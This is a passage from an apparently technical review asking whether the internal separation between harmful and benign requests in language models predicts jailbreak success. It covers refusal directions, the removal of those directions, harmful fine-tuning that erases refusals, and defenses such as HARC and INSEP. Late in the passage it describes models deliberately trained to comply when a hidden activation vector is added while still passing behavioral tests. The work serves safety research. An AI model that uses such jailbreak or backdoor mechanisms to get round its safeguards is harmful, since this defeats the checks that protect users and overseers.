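The first ratio is high if jailbreaks differ from benign conversations about as much as direct harmful requests do. The second is high if jailbreaks differ from refusals by about the same amount throughout the conversation.

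The closest equivalent to a harmful–benign d′ is JSS(direct request, benign), which is in the denominator of the first ratio. If nothing else changes, a model that separates direct harmful requests from benign conversations more widely gets a lower score. Doubling every divergence would leave the score unchanged. A strong correlation between this score and safety therefore would not show that models with a larger d′ are safer.

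Lin and colleagues ranked models by this score and by their average results on 21 red-teaming tests, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report that the rankings were almost identical within model families, and that τ fell slightly but stayed high as they added more models.

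The scores in their appendix don't support that claim for the whole pool. Across 35 models, the combined score (the two ratios averaged as described above) has a τ of only about 0.09 with the appendix's overall safety score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest combined score of the 35 and the third-highest safety score. The overall safety score follows the results of the 21 tests but is not their plain average, and it may not be the score Lin and colleagues used for their ranking.

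Agreement is better within a single family, Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Combined N-GLARE score | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 44 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.49 | 52 |
| 3 billion | 0.37 | 51 |
| 7 billion | 0.49 | 55 |
| 14 billion | 0.43 | 69 |
| 32 billion | 0.50 | 69 |
| 72 billion | 0.59 | 79 |

For these seven models, number of parameters ranks safety at least as well as separation does. Separation gives a τ of 0.62 using unrounded scores, while number of parameters gives 0.90, or 0.71 if the plain average of the 21 tests replaces the overall safety score.

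The ranking also depends on which dataset the conversations come from. Lin and colleagues ranked the models on four jailbreak datasets, and the rankings had an average pairwise τ of 0.54. This means that two datasets put about 77% of model pairs in the same order, on average.

### Separability during training

Comparing versions of one model removes most differences between model families. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model many times with DPO, training it to prefer safe answers in some runs and harmful ones in others. Separability and refusals tended to change together, but separability usually changed first. It fell before the refusal rate in about 76% of the runs that trained for harmful answers. In the runs that trained for safe answers, separability between jailbreaks and refusals changed first in 74%, by a median of 4.4 training steps.

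Separability did not consistently change before the share of unsafe answers, which is closer to an attack success rate than the share of refusals is. For the jailbreak–refusal comparison, separability changed before the unsafe share in 45% of runs and after it in 48%. Separability may give a short warning that a model is about to refuse less, but these results give little reason to expect a warning of more harmful answers. The runs are also not independent tests, because they differed only in which parts of the model the training adjusted and how strongly.

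*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match with attack success. Its score measures how well a model's refusal directions line up, layer by layer, with those of a related reference model. The researchers calibrated the score on the attack success rates of the reference and several other models. On 18 new variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of attacks that failed and ordered 83% of model pairs correctly.

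This is good evidence that an internal score can help rank related models, but not about separation. A model's refusal direction can match the reference model's whether its harmful and benign requests lie far apart or close together.

### Prediction from replies alone

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted attack success from models' replies, without using activations. They collected 82 models from 24 providers and used 79 of them for prediction. Their 2,622 prompts were mostly jailbreak attempts. They sent a new model a small random sample of these prompts and converted its replies into vectors with a separate text-embedding model. Models with similar replies lie close together on the resulting map, so they predicted the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours.

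Helm and colleagues combined this prediction with the success rate in the sample. Their most accurate version also used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that accounts for some prompts being harder to resist than others. They fitted the methods on 50 models and tested them on the other 29, over 200 random splits. With five prompts, the most accurate version had an average error of 10.8 percentage points when a keyword search identified refusals. With 50 prompts, combining the map and the sample identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

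Replies to harmless prompts also predicted attack success, about as well as replies to a typical category of attack. Susceptibility therefore seems to be related to how a model replies in general, and models from the same developer often reply in similar ways. The average of the known attack success rates for a provider's other models was also a useful prediction. When a language model judged the attacks, Helm and colleagues needed up to five prompts to predict better than that average. An internal score could likewise correlate with attack success only because it reflects who made the model.

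The simplest alternative is to try some attacks and count how many work. If a model's true attack success rate is 40%, a sample of 50 attacks estimates it with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. At that sample size, adding the map reduced Helm and colleagues' average error by at most 0.3 points. To be useful for prediction, a separation measure would have to improve on this baseline or predict success for kinds of attack that the sample does not cover.

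Attack success can also vary widely within one model. When Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A separation score computed once for the model could not predict any of this variation. If system prompts affect jailbreaks as they affected ordinary refusals in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, much of the variation may come from changes in the threshold.

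### Why correlations across models can mislead

A sample of 40 models contains less information than 40 independent models would if many of them share a developer, pretraining data or a base model. Suppose there are eight families of five models, and that separation and attack success each have a correlation of 0.8 between members of the same family. The 40 models are then worth about 11 independent ones for estimating the correlation between the two measures. If the observed correlation is 0.5, treating all 40 as independent gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.70. With 11, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with no relation.

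Model size can also produce a correlation between separation and attack success, as in the Qwen2.5 models. Larger models may both represent harm more clearly and receive more safety training. They usually have longer activation vectors, which changes the sampling error in an estimated d′. Adjusting for size is difficult with only a few model families because size may relate to safety differently in each family.

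Researchers can also find a correlation by chance if they try enough formulas. They can vary the layers, tokens, prompts and distance measure, and combine several results into a ratio or a weighted average. Suppose they try 20 unrelated formulas on ten models, and none has any real connection with attack success. Half the time, the strongest correlation will still be at least 0.67 in absolute value. Lin and colleagues' two ratios and equal weights do not follow from the theory, so a formula like theirs has to be tested on new models.

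Finally, models may differ too little in separation for a correlation to show. In Sim and Park's study, d_a ranged only from 2.2 to 2.5 across nine models. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the standard error of a d′ of that size is about 0.18. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors are independent between models, even a perfect correlation with attack success would be measured as about 0.48. Using the same prompts for every model reduces this noise if the errors are similar across models. Attack success rates may also differ too little, for example when a weak attack fails against almost every model.

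### A study that would settle the question

Determining whether separation tracks attack success requires many unrelated models. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 independent models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Helm and colleagues' collection covers 24 providers, which is too few for either. A study should include several model sizes from each family and, where possible, several pretraining runs, since Chang and colleagues found that identically trained models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

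The researchers would give every model the same matched pairs, including pairs that text classifiers cannot separate. They would use other prompts to fit directions and choose layers, and publish their formulas before running any attacks. They would report d_a together with the threshold. They could also test AQI, N-GLARE and a third competing measure, which *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes for comparing how models recognise danger before they begin to reply.

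The attacks would include a fixed set of jailbreaks and an adaptive attacker with the same budget for every model. A judge validated against human ratings would count only harmful answers as successes. The researchers would take all measurements with one system prompt and repeat them with other prompts.

The researchers would leave out one model family at a time and predict its attack success rates using data from the others. They would first use model size, refusal rates on plain harmful and benign requests, and replies to 50 attacks as predictors, then add d_a. If adding d_a reduced the prediction error, separation would provide information beyond those simpler measures. If the error stayed the same despite a high raw correlation between d_a and attack success, separation would probably be a proxy for something easier to measure. A lack of improvement would be informative only if the differences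 in d_a between models were clearly larger than its sampling error.

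## Comparisons between prompts: which jailbreaks get through?

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because models differ in size, developer and training as well as in separation. Comparing prompts within one model avoids this problem, and thousands of jailbreak prompts can each serve as a data point. Researchers can then test whether prompts with lower internal scores are more likely to get a harmful answer.

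### Scores of successful jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the end of the request in a middle layer. They scored each prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation and this direction.

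In most of the models, successful jailbreaks scored clearly lower than harmful requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B. It was much smaller in MPT 7B, although five types of jailbreak succeeded there more than three-quarters of the time.

Jailbreak types that lowered the harmfulness score more did not consistently succeed more often. One of the two types that lowered the score most succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B, the second-lowest rate among the 13 types that Ball and colleagues studied most closely. In Qwen, another type succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small drop in the score. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the score may not be the only way for a jailbreak to succeed, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

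Their averages cover only successful jailbreaks. If a wrapper lowered the scores of successful and failed attempts equally, the successful ones would still score lower than plain requests. Testing whether the score predicts success requires failed attempts too. Luo and colleagues' wrapped requests included both, and the successful ones tended to score lower than the failed ones.

A cosine can also fall when the score v · x does not, because the cosine divides the score by the length of the activation. In the earlier two-number example, the average harmful activation (5, 4) has a score of 6.2 and a cosine of 0.97 with v. If a wrapper added an unrelated third number of 8, the score would still be 6.2, but the cosine would fall to 0.61.

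In a larger test, Chang and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and defined a prompt's vulnerability as the share of coherent replies that were not refusals. In all 12 models, prompts with higher scores along the refusal direction tended to be less vulnerable, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78 after correction for sampling noise. If scores and vulnerability were normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen prompts would be the less vulnerable one in 69% to 78% of cases.

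### Two signals at two positions

Ball and colleagues measured their harmfulness score at a marker that the chat software adds after the request. The score may partly reflect refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations after the user's words can depend more on the model's response than on whether the request is harmful. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, they found similar but smaller drops in every model except MPT 7B.

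Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues ran a causal test to check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. They then shifted the activations along one direction or the other.

| Request | Original answer | Shift along the harmfulness direction | Shift towards refusal |
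|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (shift towards harmful) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (shift towards harmless) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways, as it should if it represents harm. The refusal direction led to "No" even for harmful requests, probably because it makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question, not because stronger refusal made those requests seem safe.

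If jailbreaks can work through either signal, neither score alone can predict all the successes. Suppose half of the successful jailbreaks lower only the harmfulness score, by two standard deviations, and the other half lower only the refusal score by the same amount, while failed jailbreaks change neither. The probability that a successful jailbreak has a lower harmfulness score than a failed one is then 0.92 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, or 0.71 overall. The overall probability is also 0.71 for the refusal score. If the two scores vary independently, the probability for their sum is 0.84.

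However, the harmfulness signal can be hard to measure. Chang and colleagues tried to read it in models from 75 pretraining runs, using the last token of the request as Zhao and colleagues had. In 71 runs, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harmfulness score. Among the requests used to find the harmfulness direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction probably reflected punctuation. Chang and colleagues stopped using it as a comparison for refusal. Zhao and colleagues' causal test suggests that their direction captured more than punctuation, since a punctuation signal should not change a model's answer about harm.

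### Attacks that lower different signals

*HARC* measured both signals in successful jailbreaks from three families (DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack). The table gives its results for layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, plain harmful requests activated both signals and benign ones activated neither.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
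|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

Surprisingly, the PAIR attacks succeeded despite a high refusal signal at the end of the prompt, so that signal alone is not enough to cause a refusal. Either the model combines the harmfulness and refusal signals, or the measured refusal direction misses part of what determines the reply. The results may also depend on the layer, since the two directions were closely aligned at layer 12 and nearly at right angles at layer 27.

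Signals measured during the reply come too late to predict whether the model will start to comply. They also reflect text the model has already written, so a high harmfulness signal may show only that harmful text is recognisable. These signals could still help a monitor interrupt a reply.

*HARC* then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to activate both signals together. The training penalised the models if a harmful prompt's cosine with either direction fell below a set margin, or if a harmless prompt's cosine with either direction rose above zero. The same rule applied to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The models also learned to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep their answers to benign requests close to the originals.

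The next table compares this method with training the model to imitate the desired replies in the same data, without the penalties on internal signals. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, including CodeAttack. Wrongful refusals are refusals to answer XSTest's safe questions.

| Model and training | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
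| Llama, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, imitation only | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, imitation only | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Imitation alone achieved at least three-quarters of HARC's reduction in attack success, but it made both models refuse many more safe questions. HARC did not, and average scores on general ability tests barely changed. This difference in refusals may come from HARC's penalties or from its requirement to keep benign answers unchanged, which the imitation training lacked.

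CodeAttack remained the most successful of the four attacks after HARC training, which would be expected if its prompts produced little harmfulness or refusal signal for the training to strengthen. *HARC* did not test attackers who adapt to the method, and someone able to retrain the model could undo the HARC training with about 160 harmful examples.

Besides coupling the two signals, the method should widen the separation between harmful and benign prompts along both directions, because it raises the scores of harmful prompts and lowers those of benign ones. The lower attack success is therefore consistent with the idea that separation protects a model, but the models were learning to write refusals at the same time, which could also explain the drop.

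### Harm signals that survive an attack

Two other studies from 2026 looked for internal signs of a request's harmfulness that remain when a model fails to refuse. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. It measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction for benign requests, refused harmful requests, and successful jailbreaks using the same harmful requests.

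They selected heads whose distributions for harmful and benign requests overlapped by less than half, which means a d′ above about 1.35 under the normal model with equal spreads. Of the 416 heads examined in Llama-3, 118 met this criterion. During successful jailbreaks, the contributions of 21 fell markedly, those of 17 rose markedly, and the other 80 changed less. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in the middle layers.

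The signal was weaker for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests, with average activation in the middle layers 28% lower in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2. The sample was also unusual, because it included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. Out of about 10,000 attempts, 176 pairs qualified for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

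It is also unclear how much of the surviving signal is about harm. Yin and colleagues traced each head's activity back to individual tokens and found that the words of the harmful request contributed about equally to the weakened and strengthened heads. The difference came from the wrapper, which lowered activity in the weakened heads and raised it in the strengthened ones. The strengthened heads might therefore be responding to the wrapper. Testing benign requests in the same wrappers would help to show how much of their activity depends on harm.

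In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead at where in a prompt the refusal signal arises. They used 40 matched pairs of prompts, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. While Qwen2.5-3B processed the benign question, they replaced some of its activations with those from the harmful one and checked whether the model then refused. Apart from the harmful word itself, the replacement worked best at the tokens just after that word, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over later tokens and only partly recovered at the end of the prompt. Reading only the last token may therefore miss the strongest part of the signal.

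Some of this persistence occurs because each activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. An attack that adds text after a request therefore cannot change the activations inside the request, so the harm signal there remains whether or not the attack succeeds. Text added before the request can change those activations.

Hu and colleagues trained a detector on these earlier activations without deliberately including the types of attack they tested it on. At a 10% false alarm rate on XSTest, it caught more than 85% of GCG attacks, which add text to the end of the prompt, and more than 97% of AutoDAN attacks, which rewrite more of it. Without the detector, the three models refused between 3% and 56% of the AutoDAN prompts. False alarms should be rarer in ordinary use because XSTest's safe questions are deliberately difficult, but 10% is still far above the rates developers accept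 in deployed filters.

Zhao and colleagues similarly built a classifier from the harmfulness signal. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Such results show that a model's activations can reveal harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. They do not show that the activations predict which requests it will refuse, because a signal that stays high in both successful and failed jailbreaks cannot distinguish between them.

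### The same jailbreaks against 150 models

Some prompts are stronger than others against any model, which could partly explain a correlation between score and vulnerability. Chang and colleagues gave the same jailbreaks to many similar models, so they could separate the strength of a prompt from the weakness of a particular model.

They started with models of one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 mixtures of data with three random seeds per mixture. A seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. They then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

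For every pair of models, they correlated the two models' vulnerability across the jailbreak prompts. Because 20 replies give a noisy estimate of vulnerability, they divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' estimates.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
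| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

All the models received the same kind of safety training, which may help explain why even the lowest correlation is high. But the pretraining run mattered much more than the data. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, the two new models and the original had an average correlation of only 0.844 with one another. Small numerical differences during training were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

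These differences affect the results of safety tests. A prompt that got past one model at least 90% of the time had a 75% chance of doing the same with a second model from the same pretraining run, and a 61% chance with a model from a different run on the same data. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of same-run pairs and 27% of different-run pairs.

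The automated judge often missed refusals. It put average vulnerability at 53%, which Chang and colleagues corrected to 28% after checking a sample by hand. To test whether such errors had produced the pattern, they labelled 1,200 replies from four models themselves. The correlation was still higher within a pretraining run (0.64) than between runs (0.48). Both values are lower than the earlier ones, partly because they are based on three replies per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

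Two models can have similar attack success rates but be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In the 12 models trained on one data mixture, average vulnerability ranged only from 46% to 51% by the judge's labels. Comparing only these averages would miss that models from different runs had partly different weaknesses.

### Giving one model another's scores

To test whether refusal scores account for these differences, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompts. For each prompt, they calculated the difference between the two models' refusal scores and the difference between their vulnerabilities. Taking differences cancels whatever makes a prompt equally strong against both models. In 72 pairs from different runs on the same data, the model with the higher refusal score tended to be less vulnerable. The relation had a strength of 0.575 at layer 13 and the last token, and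 0.306 at layer 11 and the second-to-last token. They had chosen the layer 13 position after exploring other models, before testing it on these pairs.

The request's final word or punctuation did not fully explain the relation. Controlling for an early estimate of the model's output reduced it only to 0.528, so the score probably reflected more than an early version of the model's answer.

They then changed the scores directly. For each prompt, they shifted one model's activation along its own refusal direction until its score matched another model's, in standard deviations from each model's average. They made the shift at the last prompt token and at every token of the reply. Let M be the original model, M′ the altered one, O the model that supplied the scores, and T the second model from M's own pretraining run. With r for the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities, the result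 is

share of the gap closed = [r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, T) − r(M, O)]

The share is 0 if M became no more like O, and 1 if M became as similar to O as it originally was to T. In the first three pairs, r rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, while r(M, T) was about 0.98.

| Scores given to the model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The other model's, at layer 13 | 0.48 |
| The same scores, assigned to the wrong prompts | −1.23 |
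| Those of a second model from the other run | 0.50 |
| The other model's, at layer 11 | 0.03 |
| No change | −0.02 |

Assigning the scores to the wrong prompts made the models less alike, so the effect depended on giving each prompt its own score. Scores from a second model from the other pretraining run worked equally well, which suggests that they reflect a lasting feature of that run. Nine further pairs averaged 0.50, with a range of 0.40 to 0.62.

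A single number per prompt therefore accounted for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks worked. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only small models, one data mixture, and one layer and position. It also doesn't explain why the same prompt scored differently in the two models.

Shifting every prompt's score by the same amount changed average vulnerability. In one model, lowering all the scores by two standard deviations raised average vulnerability from 48% to 74%, and raising them equally lowered it to 21%. Shifts of half a standard deviation changed the average but left the pattern across prompts almost the same, with correlations of about 0.99. In signal detection terms, a uniform shift acts like moving the threshold. Exchanging scores prompt by prompt changed the individual margins but altered average vulnerability by at most 1.4 percentage points.

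### From prompts to models

A prompt's score provides information that a model's average separation (d′) does not, because two models with the same d′ can place the same jailbreak on opposite sides of their thresholds. Developers could use these scores to choose which prompts to test more thoroughly after retraining a model.

If someone has already tested a jailbreak on a similar model, those results may be a better guide than internal scores. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a prompt's vulnerability in another model had an average correlation of about 0.8 with its vulnerability in the target model. The target model's own refusal score had a correlation of at most 0.78 in absolute value, but they measured it at layer 11, where the score was less informative than at layer 13. Internal scores should be most useful for new jailbreaks and for finding weaknesses that similar models do not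 share.

But a relation that holds within each model may not hold between models. In an earlier example, only the lowest-scoring requests got through in both models, yet the model with a d′ of 4 and a high threshold was easier to jailbreak than the one with a d′ of 2 and a lower threshold.

The score exchange by Chang and colleagues shows that a jailbreak's position relative to other jailbreaks affects whether it works, but it, too, cannot settle whether a wider gap between harmful and benign requests makes a model safer. They expressed scores in standard deviations from each model's average, which removed differences between the models in average score and spread, and they never compared the jailbreaks' scores with those of benign requests. Researchers would have to change the gap while keeping the threshold and the attacks the same.

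## Experiments that change the representation

Researchers can edit a model's activations, or retrain the model to change them, and then check whether its refusals change too. The argument that a small separation makes a model easier to jailbreak has three premises: the model uses the measured direction to decide whether to refuse, attacks do not shift scores further when the separation is larger, and the threshold stays the same. Most of these experiments test whether the model uses the direction or whether the threshold stays the same.

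### Directions that control refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues turned refusal off and on in 13 open models by changing activations along a single direction. They turned it off by subtracting each activation's component along that direction, and on by adding the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts at one layer. After this addition, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

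These results support the premise that models use the direction, but neither change isolates the effect of separation. Removing the direction gives every request a score of 0, which eliminates d′ along the direction but evidently also puts all the scores on the compliant side of the threshold. Adding the vector raises harmful and benign scores equally at that layer, so d′ there stays the same and the effect is like lowering the threshold.

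Refusal in some models also depended on more than this score. Removing the direction set the score to 0 for every request, but Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to only 23% of HarmBench requests when it had its system prompt, compared with 80% when it didn't. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

Later work found more directions that control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of directions made by adding perpendicular vectors in any non-negative amounts. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. A d′ measured along one direction can therefore understate the separation available to the model. If d′ were 1 along each of five perpendicular directions, and the scores varied independently, the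 best combination would have a d′ of √5, or about 2.2.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and benign requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Like the steering vectors of Dong and colleagues, all 11 seem to have acted mainly on the criterion.

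Removing a direction showed a larger difference. Without the safety direction, the models refused almost no unsafe requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

The direction that controls refusal may also differ between models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, removed several candidate directions from six models, one at a time and at a single layer. In four of the models, at least one removal clearly reduced refusals, while removing a random direction had little effect. Removing the difference-in-means direction reduced refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the clearest effect came from removing the direction in which activations varied most.

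The separation between harmful and benign requests did not indicate which models would refuse less when a direction was removed. On new prompts, the two kinds of request were 3.0 standard deviations apart in Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.9 apart in Gemma 2 9B, but removing a direction never clearly reduced Gemma's refusals. Gemma may still use one of these directions, because Lee and colleagues intervened at only one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed theirs at every layer.

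How much refusal depends on a single direction may be a product of the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured this with the stable rank of a matrix M whose rows are the harmful activations minus the benign average:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values of M) / (largest squared singular value of M)

The singular values measure how far the rows extend in perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and it rises as they spread over more directions. Labunets trained versions of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the training refusals from 1 to 16. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and removing one direction then eliminated fewer refusals. The versions refused at similar rates before the removal, so the comparison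 is reasonably fair, but it covers one model and few prompts.

### Separation that comes from pretraining

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, base models already separated harmful from benign requests with a d_a of about 2, only 0.4 to 0.6 lower than in their chat versions at the same layer. The researchers gave both versions the same tokens, including the chat formatting, so only the weights differed.

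A separation of about 2 does not make a model refuse. Labunets found that the base version of OLMo-2 1B rarely refused harmful requests, and that removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. The next version, trained on example conversations, refused nearly all harmful requests. The base model therefore does not use the direction. In a chat model, much of the measured separation may have existed before the training that connected it to refusal.

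Later stages of training can also change how much a model depends on a direction without changing the direction much. In OLMo-2 1B, the refusal direction, its length before scaling, and the stable rank all stayed nearly the same from the first round of chat training to the final version. But removing the direction eliminated far fewer refusals in the model from the first round than in later versions.

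### Refusals lost while separation remains

Further training on harmful examples can make a chat model stop refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports the effects of this training on six models, using up to 100 examples. With 100 examples, refusals of AdvBench requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. A probe fitted before this training to distinguish harmful from benign prompts still had an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997 afterward in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer and the number of examples, and 0.750 to 0.995 across all six models.

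These figures are somewhat high because the researchers tested the probe on the prompts they had used to fit it. On new prompts in the damaged Llama models, AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the prompts' wording. The remaining separation was substantial (a d_a of 1.3 to 2.2), although wording might explain much of it in the weakest cases.

The scores had shifted relative to the probe's threshold. With the old threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests, and it tended to be lower when the average score had moved further. In some models, the probe now labelled almost every prompt benign. Choosing a new threshold using only benign prompts raised accuracy on new prompts in Llama from 60% to 71%, averaged over the two groups.

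This shift could explain why the refusals disappeared, but the probe's threshold is not the model's own. To locate the damage, the researchers replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original model's activations for the same prompt, repeating this for every token of the reply. At about layer 15 of 32 and later, this restored most of Llama's refusals, while inserting the original model's activations for a benign prompt did not. Restoring only the part along the refusal direction recovered few of Llama's refusals, so a shift in that single score does not explain the damage.

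The researchers then repeated the harmful training with Llama's first 18 layers locked, so the activations in those layers, and any score or d′ computed from them, stayed the same. Refusals still fell to between 0% and 1%, and a safety classifier rated at least 89% of the replies unsafe. Locking the layers helped only when there were very few harmful examples. With five examples, the model still refused at least 91% of requests.

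In this experiment, the later layers came to use the same information differently, so we cannot assume that the threshold is the same for a model and its retrained versions. Two unrelated models could also differ in this way. The problem matters less when comparing two jailbreak prompts on the same model, because a prompt cannot change the model's weights.

### Refusals kept while separation disappears

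Anyone who has a model's weights can estimate its refusal direction and remove it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to prevent this by training models so that harmful and benign requests overlap along the estimated direction. At each layer, the training reduces the quantity

(m₁ − m₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²)

where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean scores along the difference-in-means direction and σ₁² and σ₀² are their variances. This is half the square of d_a. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing the harmful requests and answering the benign ones that it refused and answered before.

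The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B. Brugere and colleagues computed the AUROC values at layer 8, on prompts they had not used to estimate the directions. The harm scores, from 0 to 1, come from a classifier that rates how far a model complied with harmful requests.

| | Original model | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, difference-in-means direction | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUROC, whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
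| Harm after removing the difference-in-means direction | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Harm after removing the whitened direction | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In a related test on the same model, d′ between the groups along the difference-in-means direction fell from 5.4 to 0.08, while the Mahalanobis distance fell from 18.6 to 4.7. Another direction therefore still separated the groups almost perfectly, although they were indistinguishable along the difference-in-means direction. If refusal had still depended on the difference-in-means direction, the model could no longer have distinguished the groups.

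In the original model, the whitened direction separated the requests slightly better, but removing it had less effect. It already separated them at the first layer, before any processing related to refusal, and Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks the content of prompts. After the training, it still separated the requests, but removing it had almost no effect. High separation along a direction is therefore poor evidence that the direction controls behavior.

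Two controls help rule out simpler explanations for the protection. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the difference-in-means direction from a different set of prompts, its AUROC rose to 0.65, but removing it still produced a harm score of only 0.03, compared with 0.49 in the original model. They also trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B without the term that reduces separation. When they removed the refusal direction, the harm score was 0.80 in the original model, 0.38 in these versions and 0.05 with the full training. Reducing the separation therefore accounted for a large part of the benefit.

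A smaller separation made these models harder to attack, the opposite of what the separation argument implies. But four of the five attacks edited the model's weights, and the fifth supplied the opening words of the model's reply. None was an ordinary jailbreak prompt, so a smaller separation might still make a model more vulnerable to those. The change also did little to protect the Llama model against further training on harmful examples, after which its harm score was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the unprotected model. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attack that searches for a new direction by optimising it on the protected model.

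### Equal probe scores and unequal robustness

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use but to comply when someone adds a particular small vector to the activations at a middle layer. They call these dissociated models.

They first checked whether a probe would detect the difference. The probe uses activations from the reply to distinguish refusals from compliant replies. They fitted it to each original model and applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. AUROC was close to 1.0 for both versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the probe's outputs for the two kinds of reply was at least 0.988, and it changed by no more than 0.002 between versions.

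They then optimised a small push to the activations at the same middle layer, without using the vector from training. Each cell in the table gives the result for the original model, followed by the result for the dissociated one.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers under an optimised push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
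| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Steps of harmful training until 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how much safety a model loses for a push of a given size. Let y be the model's normal reply to a request x, and y′ its reply when a push δ changes the activations at layer ℓ. S is another model's rating of how harmless a reply is. Then

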